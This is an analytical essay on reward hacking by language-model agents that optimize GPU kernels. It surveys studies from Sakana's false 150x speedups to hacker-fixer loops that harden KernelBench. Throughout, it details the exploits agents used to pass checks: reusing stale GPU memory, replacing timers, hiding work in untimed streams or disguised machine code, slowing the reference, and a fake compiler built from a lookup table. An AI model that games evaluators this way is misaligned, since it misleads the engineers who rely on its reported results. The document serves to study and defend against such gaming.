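Formal proof is rarely practical, so engineers mostly depend on somebody noticing when a high score is false. Defenders of narrow AI expect someone to notice before the design does much harm. Whether anyone does depends on who checks the design, how soon, and what they compare the score with.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. Language models translate a PyTorch operation into a kernel. An evolutionary search then produces variants, times them and gives the best back to the models as examples. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported the company's claim that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Sakana also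 released more than 17,000 kernels that it called verified.

main_horse, a user of the social network X, tested a kernel with a claimed speedup of 150× and reported that it was three times slower than PyTorch. The evaluator had run the PyTorch version first, which left the correct answer in the GPU's memory. Freeing a block doesn't normally erase it, and the next request for a block of that size often gets the same one. A kernel could therefore allocate space for its output, skip some or all of the work, and pass the check with PyTorch's answer. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a post by the benchmark's creators, lists this among the common ways of gaming the benchmark.

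Sakana's report is dated 20 February. By 24 February, the company had confirmed the exploit, said that the system could find others, and apologized. Sakana responded quickly, but it had missed the exploit despite already knowing about similar tricks. Before the apology, Halfacree reported that Sakana had discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

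The corrected version of *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) credits main_horse and says the exploit worked "in a small percentage of cases". It gives a median speedup of 1.34× across all 250 KernelBench tasks. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the gain would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia article.

That September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when they left out the tasks with exploitable faults. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. As with CUDA-L1, a few of these can dominate the average: if 197 kernels average 1.49× and three report 100×, the mean is nearly 3×. So an exploit that rarely works can still account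 for half of a headline result. (Sakana's announcement page now carries the abstract of this later paper instead of the original claims.)

A claimed speedup of 150× is suspicious, and anyone with a suitable GPU could test it because Sakana had published the code. Nobody had the same reason to retest a kernel with a claimed speedup of 1.3×. Outsiders can check much less when the designs are secret, which is partly why the argument over AlphaChip has lasted for years.

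### Checks that run before a result counts

Automatic checks can catch gaming before anyone publishes a result. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe a kernel benchmark from Nvidia with 235 tasks taken from the code of 124 AI models. To get strong kernels for comparison, they had language model agents work on every task for several rounds, each building on the valid solutions from the last. Their checks rejected 589 of about 4,060 submissions (14.5%).

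| Exploit | Submissions rejected | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower precision than the task specifies | 259 | Tighter limits on numerical error |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | Checking that the original functions are still in place |
| Moving work to an untimed stream | 100 | A ban on extra streams |
| Returning a stored answer | 67 | New copies of the inputs at new memory addresses |
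| Others, such as hiding work in background threads | 29 | Thread counts, repeated tests on random inputs, a language model that reads the code |

(The 29 in the last row is the remainder, if each submission counts once.)

Some of these exploits are more serious than others. An agent that does 32-bit arithmetic in 16 bits and converts the result back is making a trade-off that human engineers often make openly. Lin and colleagues allow it if the data types match and the errors stay very small. But replacing the clock makes the kernel look faster without changing how long it takes. Without the precision cases, the rejection rate is about 8%.

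It can also be hard to tell an exploit from a bug. One agent used a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of GPU work so that a program can replay it with little overhead. Its kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so the first pass calculated the right answer and satisfied the correctness check, but the recording was empty and the timed replays did nothing. A human programmer could make the same mistake by accident and believe the speedup was real.

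Other submissions contained machine code disguised as ordinary text, which the program decoded and loaded when it ran. A person or language model reading the source code would have seen only a long string of characters. Lin and colleagues have people review a kernel's code only when it is about to become the benchmark's new baseline.

The defences also exclude some legitimate designs. A kernel can use several streams to run independent steps at once, but the benchmark bans this entirely, so an entrant may be unable to reproduce the baseline they have to beat. Lin and colleagues accept this restriction because the large kernels in language models usually gain little from extra streams. They also rely on PyTorch's memory manager, which keeps freed memory for later use. This can put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on tasks that need more than half of the GPU's memory.

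*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, makes similar compromises. It restricts submissions that use several streams, and precompiled code may need a manual review. The paper describes the defences without saying exactly what triggers them, presumably so that nobody can design a kernel to evade them.

### What the hardware limit can show

The ReLU kernel's speedup was impossible because its reported time was below the hardware limit for moving the data. Lin and colleagues calculate such a limit for every task, and they include the arithmetic as well:

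minimum time = max(operations / peak throughput, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The first term is the time the arithmetic would take at the GPU's full speed. The second is the time it would take to move the data between the processor and its main memory. A GPU can do both at once, so the limit is the larger of the two rather than their sum.

Suppose a kernel has to read and write a total of 2 GB on the Nvidia B200 used in this benchmark, which has a bandwidth of 8 TB/s. Moving the data takes at least 0.25 ms. If the evaluator reports 0.01 ms, the kernel would have needed a bandwidth of 200 TB/s, so the reported time must be false. A reviewer can tell this without finding the exploit or reading the code.

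For some tasks, the arithmetic sets the minimum runtime. One task from the language model Jamba multiplies two matrices and adds a third. Moving the data, about 126 MB, takes at least 0.016 ms, but the arithmetic takes at least 0.06 ms, so the task can't finish in less than 0.06 ms.

The calculation has to match what the kernel needs to do. If some of the data is already in the GPU's cache, a small store of fast memory, the kernel doesn't have to fetch it from main memory, so Lin and colleagues clear the cache before every timed run. They also calculate the limit from the sizes of the arrays, not their contents, so a kernel can legitimately beat it when the contents allow a shortcut. In its corrected report, for example, Sakana still claims a speedup of at least 50× for multiplying by a diagonal matrix. This could well be genuine, because nearly every entry in a diagonal matrix is zero and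 a kernel can skip the zeros. When a time falls below the limit, Lin and colleagues therefore inspect both the kernel and the calculation before deciding which is wrong.

A false time above the limit gives no such warning. If PyTorch takes 1 ms and the limit is 0.25 ms, any false speedup up to 4× is physically possible. The gap is often much larger. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and how close it came to the hardware limit. They note that a kernel can be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take over 10 times as long as the limit. On such a task, PyTorch takes over 100 times as long as the limit, so a false 100× speedup would still be physically possible.

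The limit also can't reveal wrong answers, because a kernel that computes at low precision actually finishes in the reported time, as does GPT-5.5's inaccurate variance kernel.

In other cases both the answer and the time are correct. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six kinds of gaming by a model trained to write kernels. In one, the model called PyTorch's existing routine, then passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it. To find such cases, the developers used a program that traces which parts of the code can run and a language model as a judge. An engineer who used the copying kernel would get correct answers at roughly PyTorch's speed, so the gaming wastes effort but does little damage.

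### How much of a false gain comes from gaming

KernelBench-Verified, the study in which GPT-5.5 wrote the ReLU shortcut, separates the model's exploits from a human mistake. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, mostly because of the fairer baseline rather than the extra tests.

Nvidia GPUs released since 2020 can multiply matrices much faster by rounding the numbers slightly, to a format called TF32. A PyTorch user can turn this on with one line of code. The KernelBench baseline left it off, so a kernel that just called Nvidia's library with TF32 enabled could appear much faster than PyTorch. This still counts as proxy gaming, but it resulted from the choice of baseline, and a model could benefit without looking for a loophole.

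Zhang and colleagues report the effects by difficulty. On single operations, GPT-5.5's speedup fell from 1.37× to 1.17× with the extra tests, and then to 0.90× with the fairer baseline. On chains of several operations, it fell from 1.67× to 0.88× with the fairer baseline, and then to 0.85× with the extra tests. On a logarithmic scale, which suits these averages because they are geometric means, the extra tests account for about 38% of the fall on single operations but only 5% on chains. These shares overstate the effect of deliberate exploits, because the tests also catch ordinary numerical mistakes.

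They also counted how many of the 250 tasks each correction affected for at least one of seven models. Only the new baseline affected 21.2% of tasks, only the extra tests affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a task counted as affected by the baseline only if a model's speedup fell by half or more, while a single wrong kernel was enough for the tests.

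The 0.88× does not mean that the models can't write fast kernels. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on the chains of operations. Those kernels also passed the extra tests.

The original KernelBench paper came out in February 2025, and Zhang and colleagues published their correction in July 2026. By their account, three other groups had improved the benchmark's tests in the meantime, but none had dealt with the TF32 problem. The slow baseline inflated many results by modest, believable amounts and went uncorrected for about 17 months in a public benchmark that many researchers used, whereas Sakana's 150× result went uncorrected for only a few days.

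### The 453 kernels that passed

Zhang and colleagues then audited the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both corrections. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, independently checked each one for incorrect shortcuts. They agreed on six. The researchers reviewed these by hand and cleared two, which hard-coded the benchmark's array sizes, a normal way to make kernels fast. They counted the other four, 0.9% of the 453, as exploits.

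One of the four came from the model Kimi K2.6. The task was to calculate the average hinge loss, a measure of how badly a classifier's predictions match the correct labels, over a table of about a billion random numbers. The kernel took labels by row instead of by column, so it used the wrong label for nearly every number. The average was still almost correct because there were so many random numbers. Scaling the inputs or flipping their signs leaves them just as random, so the kernel passed all four versions of the test, with a speedup of 8.3×.

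Another came from GPT-5.5, which had to multiply the numbers along each row and record the running product. Its kernel stopped as soon as the product reached zero and left the rest of the row as zeros. This gives the right answer for finite numbers. But the test used random numbers between 0 and 1, and within about 150 of the row's 32,768 steps their product becomes too small for the computer to represent and rounds to zero. The kernel therefore skipped nearly all the multiplications. Its 4.3× speedup is misleading because it couldn't skip them on inputs whose product never reaches zero.

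Claude Sonnet flagged this kernel for a different reason, which was wrong. Its explanation was that the kernel would leave zeros in the output even when the product never reached zero, but the code keeps multiplying in that case. So the two judges can give the same verdict even when one judge's explanation of the code is wrong.

The figure of 0.9% is probably too low. Claude Sonnet alone flagged eight more kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happen to give acceptable answers on the test inputs. Adding them makes 12 wrong or misleading kernels, or 2.6%. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly over unusual inputs such as the special value for "not a number". Whether those should count depends on what the kernel is for. Counting them all brings the total to 46, or about 10%.

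Neither judge flagged the other 405 kernels. Some could still be wrong, especially since the judges agreed on only six of the 48 kernels that at least one flagged. GPT-5.5 also judged some of its own kernels. The result is still fairly good news for defenders. After tests with one realistic baseline and three extra versions of the inputs, most of the apparently fast kernels also passed a separate reading of their code.

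### The cases that nobody noticed

The literature includes only the proxy gaming that somebody noticed. Sakana's 150× kernel was easy to doubt, and the ReLU shortcut had the highest speedup in its benchmark. If people mostly investigate astonishing results, the known cases will make gaming look more extreme and easier to spot than it usually is.

The 14.5% in SOL-ExecBench counts only the submissions that the checks caught. If the checks raise no false alarms and catch 90% of gamed submissions, the true number is about 650, or 16% of the total. If they catch only half, it is about 1,180, or 29%. Choosing between these figures requires measuring what share of gamed submissions the checks miss.

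Researchers can test how well an evaluator detects faults by introducing known errors into correct kernels and counting how many it accepts. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) applies this method, called mutation analysis, to GPU kernel benchmarks. An evaluator that accepts 30% of planted errors probably misses many natural ones too. However, the estimate depends on which errors are planted, and an optimizer may find a kind that the researchers didn't think of.

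Another method is to run a stricter audit on designs that have already passed. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for six validators, programs that accept or reject kernels. Its audit tests kernels on more kinds of input, checks whether they secretly hand their work to a forbidden library, and checks whether the timer covers all the work. The audit was applied to 716 kernels. Among those that a validator had accepted and for which the audit was conclusive, 51.7% to 66.9% failed, depending on the validator.

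This does not mean that over half of the kernels accepted in ordinary use are bad, because the 716 included some that the researchers had constructed as test cases, and a kernel could fail for using a forbidden library even if its answers were right. Li, Song and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to how engineers use validators, choosing at most one kernel for each of 232 tasks. Depending on the validator, 15.1% to 40.5% of the chosen kernels were unsafe by the study's standard. This is strong evidence that routine checks can miss many unsafe kernels, although the rate would be different for another set of kernels.

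The stricter audit did much better on the kernels it chose, but it supplied one for only 62 of the 232 tasks (27%), while the six validators supplied kernels for between 40% and 90%. Of the audit's 62 kernels, 60 were clean, one was unsafe and one had no independent review. Engineers who need a kernel for every task would have to check kernels for the other tasks some other way or keep using PyTorch.

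Language models can read far more code than people can, but they are not yet a dependable substitute for running it. Lange, Sun and colleagues tuned prompts for models that predict whether a kernel is faulty before anyone tests it on a GPU. On a balanced set of 30 kernels, the version that looked for numerical errors was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They used it only to decide which kernels to test on the hardware first, which seems sensible at that accuracy.

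### When the true measurement is slow

All these audits were possible because kernels are quick to test. Lange, Sun and colleagues say that compiling a kernel takes at least a minute and running it usually takes milliseconds. At a minute each, one GPU could compile all 17,481 kernels that Sakana's evaluator had marked as correct in about 12 days, and 100 GPUs could do it in about three hours.

Rare faults are hard to rule out when tests are slow. To be 95% confident that a design fails on fewer than one input in a million, engineers need about three million random tests without a failure. On one machine, these would take 50 minutes if each test took a millisecond, but over 340 years if each took an hour, as a detailed physical simulation might. Engineers would then have to settle for a much weaker guarantee or find a faster test, which would usually be less faithful.

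Even a kernel can have faults that take a lot of computing to detect. For example, it may be slightly less accurate than the version it replaces but stay within the allowed error. If a neural network runs it millions of times during weeks of training, the small errors might cancel out or build up. To find out, engineers would have to train the network with each version and compare the results, perhaps several times, because training also varies by chance. Lange, Sun and colleagues go a little way towards this by including kernels for training a small image classifier in their new benchmark. Testing every kernel in a large language model this way would take far too much computing.

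Chip designers do make the expensive measurements, at least for the layout they intend to manufacture, so they will find out if it is too slow to meet its specification. If it meets the specification but another layout would have been 5% faster, they may never know, because they would have to finish the other layout to see the difference. This is probably the hardest kind of gaming to notice.

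## Whether repairs keep pace with stronger optimization

Once engineers notice a gamed design, they can withdraw it and fix the evaluator. The fix lasts only if it makes the remaining exploits too rare for the next search to find. If a fix makes exploits ten times rarer and the next search tries ten times as many designs, engineers should expect as many gamed designs as before. The defence of narrow AI therefore depends on evaluators improving at least as fast as optimizers.

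### Longer searches

The most discouraging figures come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper listed for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Its four authors work at Weco AI, a company that builds agents for optimizing code. Their later paper, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), covers larger programs and reprints the first in an appendix as a "previous version" of the same work. The two papers use different tasks but share authors and a basic method, so neither independently confirms the other.

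In the earlier paper, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each optimized 43 kernels from KernelBench and worked on 10 problems from ALE-Bench, which covers tasks such as scheduling and packing. For 100 steps, an agent edited the code, ran a public test and built on promising candidates. For KernelBench, the public test timed each kernel alone. The researchers also put the kernels into programs that train whole neural networks and measured the training speed, which the agent never saw. For ALE-Bench, the public score used a few test cases and the private score used the full set.

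Zhao and colleagues counted an optimization as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. By that definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking.

This definition also covers ordinary overfitting, in which a program suits the particular test cases better than the general problem. For ALE-Bench, Zhao and colleagues say that their measure captures this overfitting. For kernels, honest work can even meet the definition. Suppose an operation takes 2% of training time and a new kernel runs it 1.5 times as fast. Training speeds up by only about 0.7%, which normal variation in timing could hide, and the kernel would then count as hacked. Other cases are real failures. For example, switching off the gradient calculation can make a kernel faster in isolation, but a network can't train without gradients.

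Between step 10 and step 100, the figure for KernelBench rose from 26.4% to 57.8%. The abstract calls this the percentage of reward hacking. The body of the paper calls it the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain. (That gap can't exceed the share of tasks with only a public gain, so on the second reading the figures may understate the hacking rate.)

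On either reading, the rise does not show that longer searches make each gain less likely to be real. Suppose three quarters of public gains are false at every stage. If agents find public gains on 35% of tasks by step 10 and on 77% by step 100, the share of tasks with a false gain rises from 26% to 58%, even though each gain is as likely to be real as before. But the extra 90 steps clearly did not eliminate the false gains.

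The researchers also tried a remedy that did not change the scoring. The agent periodically reviewed its own history for signs that it was exploiting the test, and any warning went into its later prompts.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
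| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the four schedules cut the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 points. Some of this may be chance, because there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. The schedule that worked best for kernels raised the ALE-Bench rate by about 21 points. Asking an agent to watch for gaming is a weak repair when the search still selects on the same public score.

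### Adding more tests

Zhao and colleagues used SpecBench to evaluate adding tests, a repair that kernel engineers also rely on. The benchmark's 30 tasks are much broader than kernel writing, ranging from a 1,500-line program that reads a common data format to the 110,000-line core of an operating system. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests.

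Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, regardless of the model. More search did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and held-out scores, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. Zhao and colleagues also let the agents see tests that combined features and were about as difficult as the held-out ones. On a database task, this reduced the gap from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one counts for about nine points. The gap rose by 25 points on a C compiler task and barely moved on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no incentive to, and may widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

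In one search on the compiler task, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Elsewhere in the search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search chose it for its higher score. New test programs would expose the trick immediately, so this exploit is easy to repair. But Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together, and no small patch to the tests fixes that.

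Human supervision can leave a similar gap. Under continuous human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler, which is 186,000 lines long and passes a standard suite of over 900 test programs. On the SpecBench compiler task, this compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the extra failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, and the standard suite doesn't include such programs.

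### Attacking the evaluator to repair it

Engineers can also look for exploits before an optimizer finds them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated this in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), using three roles. A hacker tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task. A fixer changes the evaluator to block the exploit, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. The hacker, which can read the evaluator's code, then tries again. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

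For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, as both hacker and fixer, then tested the repaired evaluator on attacks by stronger models. The success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. When they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 15 published exploits to imitate, the repairs reduced its success rate from 62% to 0%. The repairs included separate processes for the reference and the candidate, unpredictable test inputs, and a timer that waits for all the GPU's streams, much like the defences in SOL-ExecBench. Because all the tasks share one evaluator, Zhong and colleagues measured these results on a single task, square matrix multiplication. The final evaluator for that task contained repairs from 13 other tasks.

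This is good evidence that a weaker model can find and fix exploits that stronger models use. But an attack counted as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12×, so the 0% does not rule out false speedups of 2× or 3×, which people are less likely to notice. The stronger models also wrote their attacks only once, and the researchers scored the same kernels against each version of the evaluator, whereas an optimizer in real use would keep searching against the repaired version.

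The hacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped after 14 rounds, about a day's work. On one task, it raised its kernel's measured speedup by slowing down the PyTorch reference. It found the reference in memory and made it do extra work before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862×. None of 49 attempts without access to the evaluator's code produced this exploit.

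Without that access or shared repairs, the hacker gave up after two rounds. The evaluator then counted as robust under the loop's own rule, but Claude Opus 4.7's attacks still succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before any repairs. So an evaluator that defeats a weak attacker may give no protection against a strong one.

Repairs can also make an evaluator reject honest work. At the end of the KernelBench run, the evaluator rejected every honest kernel from the two stronger models. To save computation, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution never called the standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking the function. After a further repair, the evaluator accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and 92% of Claude's, and still rejected all the attacks.

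The loop did less well on Terminal Bench, where agents carry out varied tasks on a computer's command line. Across 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 39% to 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks and from 50% to 39% for attacks based on exploits people had found. The share of honest solutions the evaluators accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the evaluator can't distinguish this from deleting the file without overwriting it. No patch to the evaluator can fix that, because it doesn't have the information needed to tell the two apart.

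The contrast gives some support to defenders of narrow AI. Kernel tasks share one evaluator and have exact references, so engineers can repair them all at once. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because an attack on Terminal Bench only had to pass, while an attack on KernelBench had to produce a reported speedup of 12×.

### A repair that held under a long search

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging case in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*. Their agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6, optimized a kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer, the part of a language model that sends each piece of text to a few of many small networks. Some early versions appeared to run over 1,000× faster because they returned stored answers, as some of the CUDA-L1 kernels had.

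The people running the project enforced rules against such tricks but did not read or edit the kernels. The agents used about a billion tokens (the units of text that language models process) on this kernel, and the final version ran 93 times as fast as PyTorch's. In the official evaluation of a kernel-writing contest, it ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, an established kernel library. The best entry in the contest's agent-assisted track had reached 1.68×. This suggests that heavy optimization can produce a real gain after engineers close an exploit, although one success is little evidence of how often that happens.

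(A speedup over 1,000× is not always false. Luo and colleagues report 1,101× for a different kernel that selects the 2,048 highest-scoring items. If there are no more than 2,048 items, it can skip the scoring entirely, but the PyTorch version does it anyway.)

### Better agents that gamed less

More capable optimization does not always bring more gaming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, also at Weco AI, had an agent rewrite the code around its language model, including its prompts, memory and search method. The system kept a rewrite only if the new agent did better on private scores that it never saw while working. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

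The researchers then tested the original agent and two of its successors on kernels, which had played no part in the selection. They placed the kernels in programs that train three kinds of neural network, making 38 pairs of kernel and program. The original agent hacked the reward in 21 pairs (55%), the successor from step 47 in 15 (39%) and the one from step 85 in 12 (32%), so the last improvement amounts to three pairs. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

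The 32% is not comparable with the 73.8% in the earlier paper. Srikanth and colleagues counted a kernel as hacked if its isolated speedup exceeded 1.02× and either less than half of that speedup remained in training or the kernel crashed there. The agents also had 20 steps instead of 100. An agent that found fewer isolated speedups would have had fewer chances to be counted as hacking, so the rate could fall without the agent's gains becoming more reliable.

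Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the fall. The final agent reminds its model that private data will decide the score, and it explores several approaches, whereas the original agent kept refining its top-scoring solution. Either change might have contributed. A penalty meant to avoid lucky high scores probably didn't, because it never changed which solution the agent submitted in the runs the researchers checked.

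The private scores may also have mattered. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a score had beaten the current agent on the public measure, so selection on that measure could have kept them. This is an example of Ngo's distinction, since the agents did not train on the measurements that decided which of them survived. After 99 rewrites, however, the private scores were themselves a target of selection, so a held-out check had to use other tasks. Besides the kernels, the researchers used four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, so its gains were not confined to the scores used to select it.

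### Scoring kernels inside the whole system

If isolated speed is a poor guide to speed in use, engineers can score the whole system. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes 31 tasks from real changes to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two systems that run language models for users. The models being tested write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming, and each kernel replaces the original in the full system. Besides testing the kernel alone, the benchmark checks whether AI models that use it stay accurate and measures how long the whole system takes.

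On average, the language models completed 18.71% of the tasks and preserved accuracy in 47.65% of cases. The whole system ran at about its original speed, with an average speedup of about 1×. These low scores show that the tasks are hard, but they don't show that the benchmark is hard to game. Huang and colleagues base that claim on the benchmark's design, arguing that a faster complete system is a real improvement, so there is less to gain from tricking a test of one part.

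The argument holds for a kernel that runs fast alone but slows down the full system, which would gain nothing. But the accuracy tests cover only some uses, and an optimizer that trained on them could produce kernels that fail on others. Engineers would then need a further held-out check on kernels that pass. *CANN Bench*, the Huawei benchmark, publishes 20 test cases per task and hides 80, but the hidden cases count toward its leaderboard scores, so a developer who submitted many kernels and kept the best would be selecting on the hidden cases too.

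### Weaker and stronger models

Baronio and colleagues, who trained the kernel-writing model Kevin, found more gaming in a weaker model with 7 billion parameters. It often copied the PyTorch reference or added code that ran the reference when its own kernel failed. They explain that the smaller model could rarely write a correct kernel, so the copies were probably the only attempts that earned any reward.

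Under their scoring formula, a correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup, so a copy that runs at PyTorch's speed scores about 1.3. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and training reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its score is above their average. If the other 15 attempts fail and score zero, the copy is nearly 4 standard deviations above average, and training reinforces it strongly. If eight of the others are honest kernels that also score 1.3 and the rest fail, the copy is only about 0.9 above, and training reinforces the honest kernels just as much.

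The larger, 32-billion-parameter model that became Kevin gamed the score more subtly. On tasks that reward merging several operations into one kernel, it merged only the easy ones and left the computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

The 2026 results partly support the idea that weaker models game more. In SpecBench, models with lower scores on a general knowledge test had larger gaps, although even the strongest had some gap. But a weak model may fail the held-out tests because it can't write a working program, and the measure doesn't separate this from gaming. In the earlier Weco paper, the ranking of three strong models by hacking rate depended on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%), while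 GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on KernelBench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%). The ALE-Bench figures are quite uncertain because they come from only 10 problems.

Greater capability probably has two opposing effects on proxy gaming. A stronger model can earn more reward from legitimate solutions, so it gains less from exploits, but it can also find exploits that a weaker model would miss. Which effect is larger should depend on the task. On an easy task such as ReLU, where legitimate solutions have little room for improvement, even a very strong model can score much higher by cheating.

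### Causes that change together

People who say that "stronger optimization" produces more gaming may mean a more capable model, a longer search or a harder task. The studies above vary each of these, but usually something else changes too.

| Source | What the researchers varied | What happened to gaming | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Search length, from 10 to 100 steps | It rose | Possibly the number of tasks with any public gain |
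| Zhao and colleagues, SpecBench | Program size | The largest gaps grew | Visible tests became sparser |
| Zhao and colleagues, SpecBench | Model capability | Average gap shrank | Often the agent software around the model |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Agent code, with the same model | It fell | Prompts, memory and search method all changed together |
| Baronio and colleagues | Model size | It became subtler | The researchers added stricter checks |

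In SpecBench, agents game more on tasks that require longer programs. This may be because the work is harder, or because the tests cover less of it. The shortest tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or about one test for every 96 lines. The longest average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or about one for every 840. If thin coverage is the cause, engineers can write more tests, but these may not help if the cause is difficulty, as the compiler task suggests.

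None of these studies separates the three causes. Doing so would require running several models at several search lengths on tasks of varying difficulty, with the same test coverage and surrounding software, and counting deliberate exploits, overfitting and honest failures separately. To learn whether repairs keep pace, researchers would then have to repeatedly fix the evaluator, let the stronger optimizers search again, and check whether the remaining exploits took longer to find each time.

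All of these experiments also used language models. The hacker in Zhong and colleagues' loop would have an even larger advantage over a chip-placement network or an evolutionary search, because neither can read an evaluator's code. But the loop only repairs programs that an agent can trick. It can't make wirelength a better predictor of a chip's timing, so engineers need a better measurement of timing.

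## Whether the harm stays contained

If evaluators don't improve as fast as optimizers, some gamed designs will pass every check, and the defence of narrow AI then depends on the damage staying small. Gaming could do harm beyond a false score by three routes:

- Engineers put a gamed design into use.
- A model that learns to game one task starts to behave badly in others.
- The optimizer acts outside its test environment to get a higher score.

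Defenders rely heavily on the premise of limited reach, so it matters which of these routes that premise closes to a specialised optimizer.

### Gamed designs in use

Even a narrow optimizer's errors can spread wherever its designs are used. They can spread fastest through a shared software library. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) uses nine faulty kernels containing mistakes typical of language models. One involves softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing each item's e^score by the sum of e^score for all items. A kernel usually processes the list in fixed-size blocks and has to fill any empty places in the last block. The filler should be minus infinity, because e^−∞ is zero and doesn't change the sum. The faulty kernel uses 0 instead, so each empty place adds e⁰, or 1, to the sum.

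Suppose the blocks hold 1,024 scores. A list of 1,024 needs no filler, so the answer is right, but a list of 1,000 needs 24 fillers. If every score is 0, each probability is 1/1,024 instead of 1/1,000, an error of about 2% that is easy to miss. If every score is −5, the correct sum is about 6.7, the filler adds 24, and the probabilities are 78% too low. An engineer who tested only lists of 1,024 could add this kernel to a library in good faith, and it would then give wrong answers to everyone whose lists didn't fill the last block.

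The library's maintainers could publish a correct version within hours of hearing about the fault. Users would still have to install it, and that would not repair earlier results. A company that had spent weeks training a neural network with the faulty kernel would have to decide whether to retrain it.

Chips are much harder to correct. In 1994, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor occasionally divided numbers wrongly. A lookup table in the chip lacked a few entries, and Intel could not add them to chips it had already sold, so it took a charge of $475 million to cover replacements. This was a human mistake, but a chip with a fault introduced by an optimizer would be just as hard to recall. Software can sometimes work around a hardware fault, though this usually makes the chip slower.

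A faulty controller for a physical process may affect only one site, but it can do damage before anyone notices the fault. Suppose engineers score a furnace controller on fuel use and the reading from one temperature sensor. An optimizer might find settings that keep the sensor at the right temperature while another part of the furnace overheats. Operators can restore the old settings in minutes, but the overheating may already have cracked the furnace lining. If a vendor sells the same controller to a hundred sites, all of them have the fault.

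### How much the lack of known cases shows

None of the kernel studies reports a confirmed case of a gamed kernel causing harm in use. The start-up Wafer describes a near miss in one of its evaluations on an AMD GPU, where a kernel returned garbage in 0.020 milliseconds and passed the correctness check. The task ended with a softmax over 16,384 classes, so the correct probabilities averaged about 0.00006. The check allowed errors of up to 0.001, so a kernel that returned only zeros could also have passed.

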